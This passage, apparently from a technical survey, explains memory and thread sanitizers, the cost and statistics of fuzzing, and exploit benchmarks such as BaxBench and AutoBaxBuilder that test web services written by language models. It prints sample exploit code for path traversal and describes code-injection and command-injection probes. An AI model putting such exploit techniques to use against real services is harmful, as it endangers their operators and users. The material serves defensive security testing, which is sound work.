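PTSan, Davis and colleagues' sanitizer, can detect accesses that jump outside their object. It gives each allocation a 16-bit number, stores that number in the unused top bits of every pointer to it, and keeps the allocation's start and length in a table. Before each access, it checks that the accessed range lies within the pointer's object. PTSan caught every MSET case where an access left its object, but none of the 42 spatial cases where the access stayed inside. It can distinguish about 65,000 live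 objects at a time, and 7 of 17 standard benchmark programs exceeded that limit.

### UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer

UBSan checks operations instead of memory. For example, it tests whether the result of a signed multiplication fits, whether a shift amount is valid, and whether an array index lies within the declared length. It therefore reports the decoder's overflow at `width * height * 4`, where the mistake is, even if the file contains no pixels. It also catches some writes that ASan misses, such as `u.name[16] = 'x'`, which exceeds the declared length of `name`. But it doesn't detect the same write through a bare `char *`, because that type doesn't include a length.

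According to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, most of the sanitizer's checks print a message and let the program continue by default. A script that looks only at the exit status would count the run as a pass. Compiling with `-fno-sanitize-recover` makes the program exit when a check fails.

The default group of checks also leaves out some dangerous errors that the C standard permits. If the decoder used unsigned 32-bit numbers, the product would still wrap to zero and the buffer would still be too small. UBSan would report this only with a separate check enabled, because unsigned wrapping is not undefined behaviour. Another optional check detects when a correct 64-bit product loses its upper half because the program stores it in 32 bits.

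Whether a UBSan report matters for security depends on what the program does with the result. An integer overflow is dangerous if the program uses the result as a buffer size, an array index or a loop limit. In a brightness calculation, it may only produce the wrong colour. An out-of-range array index is itself a memory error. A misaligned pointer often works on common desktop processors and mainly causes trouble on others.

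The compiler can also make an apparently harmless overflow dangerous, because it may assume that undefined behaviour never happens. Programmers often guard against overflow like this:

```c
if (base + offset < base)
    return ERROR;
```

If the numbers are signed, the compiler may assume the sum never overflows and simplify the condition to `offset < 0`. The guard then misses positive offsets large enough to make the sum overflow. UBSan has an option to silence reports about this common pattern, but LLVM's manual warns that the compiler may still optimise on the same assumption.

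Marini, Gorter and colleagues (2026) found in *CombiSan* that only 57% of projects in OSS-Fuzz enabled UBSan, compared with 77% for ASan. In one project they tested, the developers deliberately left some overflows in place because similar software had them. Some programs triggered a UBSan report on every input, which normally makes fuzzing with UBSan impractical.

### MemorySanitizer

ASan and UBSan do not report the decoder's second flaw, where leftover data remains in the picture when a file stops halfway, because reading that data is a valid access to live memory.

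MSan records whether the program has initialised each piece of memory since allocating it. It passes the "uninitialised" mark along with the value through copies and calculations, and reports an error only when the program uses the value in certain ways, because C programs may legitimately copy uninitialised bytes, such as the padding in a structure. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* lists the main uses that trigger a report: choosing a branch, computing an address, passing a value to or from a function, and handing data to certain library calls.

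The libFuzzer harness for the thumbnail decoder does none of these with the pixels, so it needs one extra call before it frees the picture:

```c
__msan_check_mem_is_initialized(pixels, pixel_bytes);
```

The harness can compute `pixel_bytes` from the width and height in the file's header and skip pictures whose size overflows. MSan then catches the second flaw on any file that passes the size check and ends before its last pixel.

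This would not work if the decoder reused one buffer for every picture. The first picture would fill the buffer, and from then on MSan would treat its contents as initialised, even when they belonged to another user. MSan can detect missing writes, but it does not track whose data a byte contains.

MSan is also hard to set up, because every library needs its instrumentation. If an uninstrumented library fills a buffer, MSan doesn't track the writes and may raise a false alarm when the program uses the data. Its runtime handles the most common C library functions, but other dependencies need rebuilding. OSS-Fuzz turned MSan off for all projects after an operating system upgrade removed the prebuilt libraries that MSan needed. Marini and colleagues later found that only 218 of 547 C and C++ projects had turned it back on.

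### ThreadSanitizer

TSan looks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes. A race can damage a data structure or let one thread free memory that another is still using. Because the result depends on timing, the program may fail once on an input and then run correctly on the same input a thousand times.

For each small piece of memory, TSan's shadow memory records a few recent accesses, including which thread made each one and whether it was a write. TSan also tracks locks and other operations that force one thread to wait for another. When a thread makes a new access, TSan compares it with the recorded ones and reports any conflicting pair whose order wasn't enforced by such an operation. In the example in LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*, a program starts a second thread, and both threads write to the same variable before the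 first waits for the second. TSan can report this even if the writes happen far apart in time.

TSan still needs a run in which different threads execute the relevant code. The thumbnail harness calls the decoder from a single thread, so TSan would have no accesses from different threads to compare. It can also miss a race if newer accesses have replaced the record of the older one in shadow memory. And it won't report a bug where locks prevent data races but don't cover all the steps that need to happen together. For example, if two uploads each check a user's storage limit under a lock, release the lock and then save their files, they can exceed the limit without a data race.

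ASan is a poor substitute for a data-race detector. One Firefox bug in Yang and colleagues' code-review benchmark let a thread read text while another was changing it. The researchers recorded a browser run that executed the affected code, and ASan reported nothing. They confirmed the bug by comparing the source code with the later fix.

### Combining sanitizers

ASan and UBSan can share a build. ASan and MSan cannot, because they arrange their shadow memory in incompatible ways, and TSan needs a separate build as well. The compiler accepts MSan together with UBSan, but the combination can miss errors. Marini and colleagues give this example:

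```c
int uninit;
if (uninit + 1)
    return 1;
```

MSan reports the use of `uninit` when it runs alone but not when UBSan has also instrumented the code. A full check of a threaded C program therefore takes at least three builds. Even when ASan and UBSan share a build, an early error can end the run before a more serious one appears, and OSS-Fuzz runs the two sanitizers separately.

Separate builds create another gap. Fuzzing is random, so each session produces different inputs, and the input that exposes uninitialised memory may come up only in the ASan session, where ASan does not report it.

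Marini and colleagues' tool CombiSan checks for all three kinds of error in one build. It gives each byte of program memory two bits of shadow memory, which show whether the byte is usable and whether the program has initialized it. CombiSan first flags every read of uninitialized memory, then reruns the input with a slower, more accurate detector to discard the cases where the program never uses the value. CombiSan also waits until the end of a run before acting on errors, so that one error doesn't hide another.

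The researchers tried it on ten programs that OSS-Fuzz tested daily without MSan. They found 81 new bugs, 38 of which were uses of uninitialised memory. Clean results from daily fuzzing had given no evidence about these errors, because none of the active sanitizers could report them.

### Slowdown and memory use

Published measurements differ in programs, machines and settings, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. An ordinary build is 1×.

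| Tool | Run time | Memory use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASan, 2012 | 1.73× | 3.37× | Serebryany and colleagues |
| ASan, 2026 | 2.17× | 3.33× | Davis and colleagues |
| UBSan | Small increase | Not stated | LLVM |
| MSan | 3× | 2× | LLVM |
| MSan, tracing where values came from | 4.5–6× | 3× | LLVM |
| TSan | 5–15× | 5–10× | LLVM |
| HWASan | 2.32–3.68× | One tag byte per 16 bytes | Davis and colleagues |
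| PTSan | 1.57× | 1.01× | Davis and colleagues |

ASan's often-quoted 73% slowdown comes from a test with the quarantine set to zero, so it leaves out a feature that ASan needs to catch many uses of freed memory. The quarantine also adds a fixed amount of memory that the 2012 figure excludes. Individual programs can differ greatly from the average. In the 2012 tests, a ray tracer's memory use rose from 17 to 371 megabytes. Most of the extra memory in those tests went into the redzones around heap allocations.

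HWASan (hardware-assisted AddressSanitizer) saves memory by using tags. *SafeFFI* (2025) describes how each block of memory, typically 16 bytes, gets a small number as its tag, and the pointer to it carries the same tag in its upper bits. A mismatch triggers a report. Unlike ASan, HWASan can catch an out-of-bounds access that lands in a distant object, but only if the two tags differ. With random 8-bit tags, a wrong pointer's tag matches about once in 256 times. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension compares the tags in the processor, which greatly reduces the overhead, but its 4-bit tags match by chance about once in 16 times.

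GWP-ASan reduces overhead by sampling. It puts a small random share of heap allocations next to inaccessible pages, so that an overflow from one of them crashes at once, and makes the allocation's own page inaccessible when the program frees the memory. The overhead is low enough for released software, where millions of users may eventually hit the bug. It is nearly useless for a single security test, because if it guarded one allocation in a thousand, it would have about a 0.1% chance of detecting one run of a working exploit.

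ASan, MSan and TSan are not meant for released programs. According to LLVM, their runtimes may make a program less secure. The tested binary therefore normally differs from the released one. UBSan is an exception because it has a minimal runtime suitable for production and a mode that stops the program at the first error without any runtime.

### Reducing the cost during fuzzing

Sanitizers slow each run, so a fuzzer tries fewer inputs in the same time. Ba and Duck (2022) report in *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors* that fuzzing with ASan takes about 2.36 times as long as fuzzing without it. Much of the extra time goes to starting and ending a new process for each input, since ASan has to set up its shadow memory every time. Their sanitizer, ReZZan, doesn't use separate shadow memory, and fuzzing with it takes only 1.14 to 1.27 times as long as fuzzing without a sanitizer.

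Another approach is to run sanitizers on only a small share of inputs. Kong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAND*, estimate that only about 1% of a fuzzer's inputs trigger bugs. SAND, now part of AFL++, runs every input on a fast build without sanitizers and records a simplified version of the input's coverage. If that simplified coverage is new, SAND runs the input again on the sanitizer builds. Because few inputs reach those builds, the user can add builds with ASan, UBSan and MSan to the same session.

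The *SAND* paper reports that, in 24-hour tests, its method found significantly more bugs than any of the fuzzers it was compared with and missed none. But this result depends on the rule that selects which inputs to check. The setting that needs the least computation checks only inputs that increase coverage, and it misses about 15% of bugs. No branch in the thumbnail decoder depends on whether the size overflowed, so a filter based on coverage might never send ASan a picture that triggers the overflow.

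CombiSan runs every input with its full set of checks, which takes 4.7 times as long as running an ordinary build. Running a build with ASan and UBSan and then one with MSan takes 7.9 times as long. CombiSan is thus much slower than SAND aims to be, but it has no filter that could discard an input that triggers a bug.

### Memory-safe languages

Rust, Go, Java and Python check array bounds and normally prevent programs from using freed memory. If the thumbnail decoder were written in ordinary Rust, the wrapped size would still give an empty buffer in a release build with default settings, but the first attempt to store a pixel would fail with an error instead of overwriting other data. The second flaw would mostly disappear because these languages do not let ordinary code read uninitialized memory, though a buffer reused between requests could still leak another user's picture.

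Rust also has `unsafe` blocks, often used to call C libraries, in which the programmer is responsible for some of the guarantees the compiler normally enforces. ASan works on Rust, but many of its checks repeat what the compiler has already proved. *LiteRSan* (2025) uses the language's rules to decide which accesses still need checks, and *SafeFFI* focuses on the boundary between safe and unsafe code. Python programs have a similar boundary wherever they call C. In the thumbnail service, a memory error in the decoder can corrupt the whole Python process, so the decoder needs the C sanitizers even though most of the service is in Python. Go's standard tools include a race detector built on TSan's runtime.

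The remaining security flaws in these languages often involve a legitimate operation with a dangerous argument. A program may start a command whose name an attacker has chosen, or open a file outside the intended folder. Jazzer, the Java fuzzer, detects such cases at the sensitive call. For instance, it intercepts Java's function for starting a process and reports a finding if the fuzzer's input controls which program will run. It also compares the program's name with a target text and uses the result to guide later inputs towards that text. Jazzer's findings are similar to the sanitizer errors that count as proof of a vulnerability in C. The contest that Sheng and colleagues entered used Jazzer to provide such proof for Java.

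A detector for the thumbnail service's path traversal could use Python's audit hooks, functions that the interpreter calls before certain operations:

```python
def check(event, args):
    if event == "open" and isinstance(args[0], str) and "w" in (args[1] or ""):
        path = os.path.realpath(args[0])
        if not path.startswith(UPLOAD_DIR + "/"):
            os.abort()

sys.addaudithook(check)
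```

When somebody uploads a file named `../settings.py`, the hook works out the real destination, finds that it is outside the upload folder and aborts the program, which a fuzzer would record as a crash. A usable version would need exceptions for log files and temporary files, and it would not check writes covered by those exceptions.

*SEMSAN* (2026) moves this kind of check into the operating system. Analysts write small programs that watch events in the Linux kernel and check them against rules about files, permissions and processes. Because these checks don't depend on the programming language, one rule about where a service may write can cover both its Python and its C code. SEMSAN works with coverage-guided fuzzers and targets path traversal, command injection and arbitrary file writes.

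None of these detectors would catch the thumbnail service's missing owner check, because the service opens the same ordinary file whether the owner or a stranger asks for it. Neither the file path nor the kernel event shows who made the request or who owns the picture.

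## What fuzzing costs, and what a run without crashes shows

A sanitizer can report a flaw only after the fuzzer has produced an input that triggers it, which may take anything from a second to several years. Suppose every run of the program has the same probability p of triggering a particular flaw, independently of all other runs. The chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding it within n runs is

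1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one input in a hundred million triggers a flaw (p = 10^−8). At 2,000 runs per second, a fuzzer makes 1.2 million runs in ten minutes and 172.8 million in 24 hours.

| Runs per second | Chance in 10 minutes | Chance in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.2% | 82% |
| 1,000 (a sanitizer halves the speed) | 0.6% | 58% |
| 200 (a harness ten times slower) | 0.12% | 16% |

Sanitizers are usually worth the slowdown they cause, but a slow harness has no benefit. Keeping the program running between inputs instead of restarting it makes fuzzing 2 to 20 times faster, according to AFL++ figures that Nicolae and colleagues cite.

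### The bill for 10,000 patches

Fuzzing 10,000 candidate patches, perhaps to compare several coding agents, takes about 1,700 CPU-hours at ten minutes per patch and 240,000 at 24 hours per patch. *Effectiveness and Scalability of Fuzzing Techniques in CI/CD Pipelines* (Klooster, Turkmen and colleagues, 2022) gives a price of $0.48 per hour for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code on rented machines. At that rate, the ten-minute checks cost $800 and the 24-hour checks cost $115,200. The 24-hour checks cost 144 times as much at any hourly rate.

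If 100 of the patches contain the flaw from the table, the short checks find about one of them and the long checks find about 82. The short checks cost less per flaw found, at roughly $670 compared with $1,400 for the long checks.

These sums cover one harness and one build. The login server Dropbear has 17 harnesses, and building each one with each of three sanitizers gives 51 programs to fuzz. Checking 10,000 patches to Dropbear would cost about $41,000 at ten minutes per program and $5.9 million at 24 hours. Any fees for models that write harnesses or exploits are extra.

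### Ways to shorten the job

Many projects test every change automatically before merging it, a practice called continuous integration. In a survey that Klooster and colleagues cite, developers most often named ten minutes as the longest acceptable time for these tests. Google's CIFuzz and GitLab's fuzzer both run for ten minutes by default, and GitHub Actions stops any job after six hours.

The simplest way to reduce fuzzing is to skip harnesses that a change doesn't affect. Klooster and colleagues compiled the harnesses of nine libraries for hundreds or thousands of successive changes and compared each compiled program with the previous version. If the two were identical, the new one didn't need fuzzing again. In seven of the libraries, an average of 55% of the programs were identical to the previous version, ranging from 20% for Lua to 64% for PHP. In the other two, the build wrote a time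 stamp or version number into every program, so no two were identical. Skipping harnesses would help less with 10,000 patches that all edit the same decoder, since each patch changes the code that the decoder's harness tests.

Reusing a corpus helps in that case, because one long session on the original program can supply seeds for all 10,000 patches. Each short session then starts from inputs that already reach deep into the code, which raises p instead of n. Directed fuzzers such as AFLGo also try to raise p, by favouring inputs that come close to chosen lines, such as those changed by a patch. They first have to compute how far each part of the program is from those lines, which can take up much of a ten-minute session. *Effective Fuzzing within CI/CD Pipelines (Registered Report)* proposes a faster method for this step, but the full evaluation is still to come.

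Klooster and colleagues also tested how many bugs short fuzzing sessions find. They ran three fuzzers with a shared corpus for between five minutes and eight hours on Magma, a benchmark that puts known bugs back into real libraries. Fifteen-minute sessions detected at least one bug in half of the libraries. Longer sessions detected more bugs in five of the nine libraries, but the gains were modest. The largest gain was in the audio library libsndfile, where sessions 32 times as long triggered only twice as many bugs. No session detected any of the four bugs in Lua. The researchers recommend 15 minutes of fuzzing for each change and eight hours overnight.

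These results may overstate how well short sessions work. Huang (2024) points out in *Investigating fuzzing strategies in a CI/CD setup* that earlier studies of this kind put several bugs into one version of a program and started from Magma's default seeds. A real project usually needs to find one new bug, starting from a corpus that has already exposed the easy ones. Klooster and colleagues also simulated successive changes by fuzzing the same code repeatedly, so they did not measure how often 15 minutes of fuzzing would catch a bug that a change had just introduced.

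Another option is to save the long sessions for risky changes. In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the days on which developers had introduced a vulnerability, using data from 15 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. Only 2.28% of the days in the data were days when this had happened. The model flagged about two thirds of them, but only about 6% of its warnings were correct. The researchers then simulated extra fuzzing after each warning, counting a day of the project's usual fuzzing as one session.

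| Number of extra sessions after a warning | Total sessions | Vulnerabilities found, of 968 | Sessions per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the number of changed lines | 11,084 | 121 | 92 |
| Median needed in other projects | 35,925 | 209 | 172 |
| Random, within the middle half of that range | 188,985 | 278 | 680 |

The method with the lowest cost per vulnerability missed seven eighths of the vulnerabilities. The most thorough method found 2.3 times as many as that method did, but needed 17 times as many sessions.

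### Why each further bug costs more

The detection formula explains this pattern. Suppose a program has five flaws, each ten times harder to trigger than the one before, and a fuzzer runs it 2,000 times per second on a machine that costs $0.48 per hour.

| p | Average time to find | Average cost | Chance in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 8 minutes | $0.07 | Nearly 100% |
| 10^−7 | 83 minutes | $0.67 | Nearly 100% |
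| 10^−8 | 14 hours | $6.67 | 82% |
| 10^−9 | 6 days | $67 | 16% |
| 10^−10 | 58 days | $667 | 1.7% |

The last column adds up to 3.0, so a day of fuzzing on one machine finds three of the five flaws on average. Ten machines would find an average of four in the same time. Each further flaw takes ten times as many machines, although ten machines find the first three much sooner than one does.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found this pattern in real programs. They ran libFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 others that each had a known vulnerability. They also ran AFL on six larger programs for four days or more. The experiments took over four years of processor time. To simulate a fuzzer with twice as many machines, they halved the time of every discovery.

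Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new vulnerabilities and crashes, and in most cases about the same amount of new coverage. Extra machines helped more with finding known vulnerabilities again. Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time this took from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequences with the example of Google, which was then fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines had stopped finding bugs, and a month of fuzzing on 2.5 million machines found five more. Once Google had fixed those five, an attacker using 250 million machines would find at most another five in a month.

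The simulation optimistically assumed that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead. The evidence is also weaker for vulnerabilities than for coverage, because it comes from only 25 known vulnerabilities and from counts of crashed sessions. Coverage didn't always grow steadily either. In Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, and coverage of the XML library libxml2 rose unexpectedly late in a long session.

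The rule also assumes that the attacker uses the same fuzzer. An attacker who uses a different harness or better seeds, or who reads the code, may easily trigger a flaw with p = 10^−10.

### How much a session without crashes rules out

The detection formula also gives an upper limit on p, the chance that a single run finds a given flaw, when n independent runs have all missed it. The probability that all n runs miss is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a flaw with a larger p would probably have been found. Statisticians call this 3/n limit the rule of three.

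If a fuzzer runs for ten minutes at 2,000 runs per second without a crash, the limit is 3/1,200,000, or one in 400,000. A flaw with p = 10^−8 is 250 times rarer than that, so the session provides almost no evidence against it. After 24 hours without a crash, the limit is about one in 58 million. A flaw at that limit would still turn up about once every eight hours if someone ran the same fuzzer again.

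The limit applies only to inputs from this fuzzer, passed through this harness to this build and judged by this oracle. The decoder's harness cannot detect the thumbnail service's missing owner check, so p = 0 for that flaw no matter how many runs are made. An attacker who understands a flaw can also write an input that triggers it on the first attempt, even if a fuzzer would need centuries to find one.

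Another estimate uses how often the fuzzer still sees something new. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares fuzzing to a survey of species in a forest. If many of the species in a sample have appeared only once, there are probably more to discover. In fuzzing, a species can be a branch of the program, and each run is a sample. Ecologists use a formula named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

expected new branches in the next run ≈ f₁ / n

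Here f₁ is the number of branches that exactly one run has taken. If there are 24 such branches after 1.2 million runs, the estimate is 24/1,200,000, or one new branch every 50,000 runs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses this method after a session that found no vulnerabilities to estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input triggers one. The method treats an undiscovered bug as an unseen species, so the chance of finding a bug can't exceed the chance of finding anything new.

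The estimate is often too high, because branches do not appear independently. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a new part of a program and takes about a thousand branches for the first time. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. They propose counting the runs that contain at least one such branch rather than the branches. Three of the 100 runs do, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of the older estimate's. Testers who waited for the older estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted seven times as much time as with the new one.

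Methods that treat every run of a coverage-guided fuzzer as a draw from the same distribution can underestimate the remaining risk. The fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries, so its chance of finding a given bug rises during the session. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this "adaptive bias" in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*.

A flaw behind the four-byte constant `THMB` shows the effect. Suppose the program compares one byte at a time, and the fuzzer has just found the third byte after 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, p should be at most 0.3%. But the fuzzer now needs only one more byte, which it has a 1/256 chance of guessing, or 0.39%. This is already above the limit, and the error would be far larger if the fuzzer had spent a million runs on an earlier obstacle. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that account for this bias.

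A simpler approach is to use the rate of discovery only to decide when to stop. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of ending a session once it finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to save money, but it does not show that the program is secure. In the thumbnail decoder, a fuzzer soon takes every branch many times. The Good–Turing estimate then falls to zero, even if no input has yet triggered the integer overflow.

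### Coverage as a measure of testing

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that ran at least once. It is a poor substitute for the number of bugs found, because many bugs appear only when a line runs with particular values. Decoding two small pictures, one complete and one cut short, runs every line of the thumbnail decoder except the one that handles a failed allocation. The faulty multiplication runs both times but gives the right answer for these pictures.

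Magma records separately whether a fuzzer reached a bug's location, triggered the bug and detected it. Coverage shows only whether the fuzzer reached the location.

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz. They could match 5,465 bug reports to the coverage before and after the session.

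| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Sessions that found a bug were much more likely to show an increase in coverage, so coverage is somewhat informative, but nearly half of these sessions showed no increase. The decreases in coverage probably come mostly from large code changes, which add lines that the fuzzer hasn't reached yet. OSS-Fuzz measures coverage only once a day, so some of the matches between sessions and coverage are imprecise.

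The coverage percentage can also fall while the testing stays the same. In the cryptography library Mbed TLS, the fuzzers ran a nearly constant number of lines across 2,247 coverage reports, but the percentage fell almost continuously because the library kept growing.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, since a fuzzer can't find a memory error in code it never runs. For a patch, the most useful figure is the share of new or changed lines that ran. This was the most important signal in Kato and colleagues' model, though part of its apparent value may be circular. In 16.1% of cases, OSS-Fuzz found the vulnerability on the day it was introduced, so the coverage report may include the runs that exposed it.

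If the changed lines did not run, fuzzing for longer may not help. Shirai and colleagues cite a study in which harness design accounted for 61.7% of the obstacles that stop coverage from growing.

### New flaws in long-fuzzed projects

Fuzzing finds the most bugs in code that nobody has fuzzed before. In Shirai and colleagues' data, 36% of projects had a bug in their first session and 20% in their second. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2.19%, even after more than 2,000 sessions. At that rate, fuzzing a project once a day would still find a bug on about eight days a year. Fuzzing a new module written by a coding agent is closer to a first session than to a two-thousandth, even if the surrounding project has been in OSS-Fuzz for years.

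Fuzzing keeps finding bugs partly because developers keep adding them. Shirai and colleagues cite an estimate that recent changes introduced 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) analysed 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found that quiet periods often ended in a sudden spike in discoveries. A few quiet weeks are therefore weak evidence that a project has run out of bugs.

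Estimates of how long a bug survives differ widely. Kato and colleagues cite one study in which OSS-Fuzz found most newly introduced bugs within a week, and another in which the median time from introduction to repair was 324 days. Developers in the second study typically fixed a bug within two days of its discovery, so nearly all of the delay came before discovery.

AI systems have begun to find flaws that earlier testing missed. In the US government contest for automatic bug-finding, Sheng and colleagues' system found 28 vulnerabilities in real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers had planted most of them, but six were previously unknown. The system ran on about 100 machines with 32 to 192 processor cores each. Böhme and Falk's result concerns more runs of the same fuzzer, so the system's success doesn't contradict it. A model that reads the code and writes inputs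 for one flaw can raise p for that flaw by many orders of magnitude.

Sometimes fuzzing had no chance of finding a bug until someone fixed the harness, as with the decades-old bug in OpenSSL. Runs without crashes on the faulty harness were no evidence that this bug was absent.

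## Running exploits against web services that agents have written

A fuzzer would upload a file named `../settings.py` to the thumbnail service only by chance, but someone who knows this kind of flaw can write the attack in a few lines. An exploit test is an attack saved as a script that can run against any service with the same API, whoever wrote the code.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BAXBENCH*, used this method to compare language models. Each of BaxBench's 28 scenarios is an OpenAPI description of a small web service, such as a calculator, a forum or an app for sharing images. The model gets this description and the name of a web framework, and writes the whole service. The harness then does four things:

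1. It starts the service in a Docker container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.
2. It runs functional tests through the API.
3. It attacks the service through the same API.
4. It searches the files and the database that the service leaves behind.

These steps don't depend on the service's internals, so the same tests work for every framework. Combining the 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks in six programming languages gives 392 tasks.

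Security experts wrote the exploits. They started from a list of suspected attacks and extended it after studying sample services written by GPT-4o and by human programmers. The exploits cover 13 CWE types, with an average of 3.3 per scenario.

Most of the exploits are black-box attacks, which only send requests to the service. One sample calculator passes the user's expression to Python's `eval` function, which runs any Python code it receives. The exploit sends expressions that run the command `whoami` or create a file called `/danger.txt`. It sends versions in Python, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby, because the service could use any of these languages. If the reply contains `root` or the file appears, the exploit reports code injection.

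Other flaws don't show up in the API's replies. A service can store passwords as plain text and still handle every login correctly. BaxBench therefore tells the model where to put the database, and the harness later searches that database for badly protected secrets. A hit is weaker evidence than a successful attack, because it shows that someone with a copy of the database could read the passwords, but not that anyone can get a copy.

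### Planting a secret outside the upload folder

The word `root` is a slightly risky sign of success, because a harmless reply that mentioned a folder under `/root` would also match. Random data avoids such coincidences. An exploit for the thumbnail service's path traversal could look like this, assuming that uploads belong in `/data/uploads` and that the session is already logged in:

```python
planted = secrets.token_bytes(16)
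picture = struct.pack("<ii", 2, 2) + secrets.token_bytes(16)
write_in_container("/data/target", planted)

for depth in (1, 2, 3):
    name = "../" * depth + "target"
    session.post(url + "/images", files={"image": (name, picture)})

after = read_in_container("/data/target")
```

The script first plants a secret of 16 random bytes in `/data/target`, one level above the upload folder. It then uploads a valid picture of 2 × 2 pixels whose 16 bytes of colour are also random. The picture must be valid because some services reject anything else before saving it. The loop tries several depths because an agent may have given each user a separate subfolder.

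The vulnerable service joins `/data/uploads` and `../target` into `/data/uploads/../target`, which the operating system resolves to `/data/target`. The picture replaces the secret.

| Contents of `/data/target` afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The uploaded picture | The service has the flaw |
| The secret, and an ordinary upload works | This attack failed |
| The secret, but ordinary uploads fail too | Inconclusive |
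| Anything else, or no file | Inconclusive |

The service's reply wouldn't reliably show whether the exploit worked, because a secure service might strip the `../`, save the picture as `target` inside the upload folder and report success. But a secure service has only a 1 in 2^128 chance of producing the right 16 random bytes by accident.

If a service lets users download files by name, the script instead requests `../target` and looks for the planted secret in the reply. Sun and colleagues count path traversal as proven only if the service reveals a planted file or writes the attacker's data outside the intended folder. They also try disguised names. In a URL, `%2e%2e%2f` stands for `../`, so a service that removes `../` before decoding the name is still vulnerable.

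The missing owner check needs a test with two user accounts, because one user has to request the other's picture.

### Results from 2025

Vero and colleagues tested 11 models. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote a correct and secure service on 37% of the tasks. OpenAI's o1 wrote working services most often (62%), but only 31% of its services both worked and were secure. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of a model's working services.

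Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside the agent OpenHands, rather than by itself, raised the share of tasks on which it wrote a working service from 53.6% to 59.5%. The share on which the service was both correct and secure did not improve, at 31.8% with the agent and 32.9% without it.

The researchers also ran Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser, on o1's 237 working services. It missed 64 services that the exploits had broken and flagged 25 that they had not. A manual review of those 25 found that 16 were false alarms, 2 concerned missing rate limits and 7 were real flaws. The exploits were therefore much more sensitive than Snyk Code, but they also missed flaws, even of types they targeted.

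### Writing exploits automatically

An expert needs about three hours to build one scenario with its tests and exploits. von Arx and colleagues automated this work with AutoBaxBuilder, in which GPT-5 writes the scenario and its tests, and four models write sample services. The difficulty is knowing whether a new exploit can be trusted, since nobody has labelled the sample services as secure or insecure. AutoBaxBuilder handles this by testing each exploit on a pair of services:

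1. GPT-5 looks for possible weaknesses in the API description and the sample services, and writes an exploit for each weakness.
2. It runs the exploit on a sample service and judges from the code and the logs whether the result is right.
3. It makes a second version of the service. If the first was vulnerable, it repairs the weakness; if the first was secure, it introduces the weakness.
4. It keeps the exploit only if the attack succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one.

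If the exploit gives the wrong result, GPT-5 revises it, for up to five rounds. The second version also has to pass the functional tests, so a repair can't just switch off a feature. For the thumbnail service, a suitable repair would save the upload under `os.path.basename(upload.filename)`, which removes any folders from the name.

Testing each exploit on both a vulnerable and a repaired version of a service catches exploits that never work and those that report every service as vulnerable. GPT-5 writes the repaired version from a description of the weakness, without seeing the exploit, because it might otherwise block only that attack and leave the weakness in place.

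But two services are a small sample, and both come from the same program. Two accepted exploits relied on quirks of their sample service. One sent dangerous files to the path `/uploads`, which the API description never mentioned, so it missed the flaw in services without that path. The other tested a login service with malformed email addresses and required the error code 422, although the description also allowed 401, so it could report a flaw in a service that followed the description.

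The rule also rejects some useful exploits. The experts' exploits broke 164 insecure services that AutoBaxBuilder's did not. AutoBaxBuilder missed 74% of these because it had discarded a suitable draft exploit for not reliably separating secure from insecure samples.

But the generated exploits tested more thoroughly than the experts' in 11 of BaxBench's 28 scenarios and covered additional weakness types in 6. For a file-search service, the experts had tried only to escape the data folder. GPT-5 hid a second command in the search text, in case the service passed that text to the command-line tool `grep`.

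The functional tests agreed with the experts' tests on 80.9% of services. Some of the disagreements exposed mistakes in BaxBench. One test expected an animation's frame durations in seconds, but the library that measured them returned milliseconds.

A new scenario takes about two hours of computing and $3.90 in model fees, plus 15 minutes for a person to check it. All 40 new scenarios cost less than $160. Each works with 14 frameworks, so this comes to less than 29 cents per task. The researchers released them as AutoBaxBench, in three levels of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the models they tested:

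| Level | Scenarios | Average number of API addresses | Average number of weakness types tested | Working | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 81% | 36% |
| Medium | 20 | 3 | 2.7 | 84% | 40% |
| Hard | 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 25% |

On the hard level, exploits succeeded against about 70% of its working services. A service fails if any attack succeeds, so one that faces more kinds of attack is more likely to fail even if it resists each kind equally well. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the services were less well defended at that level.

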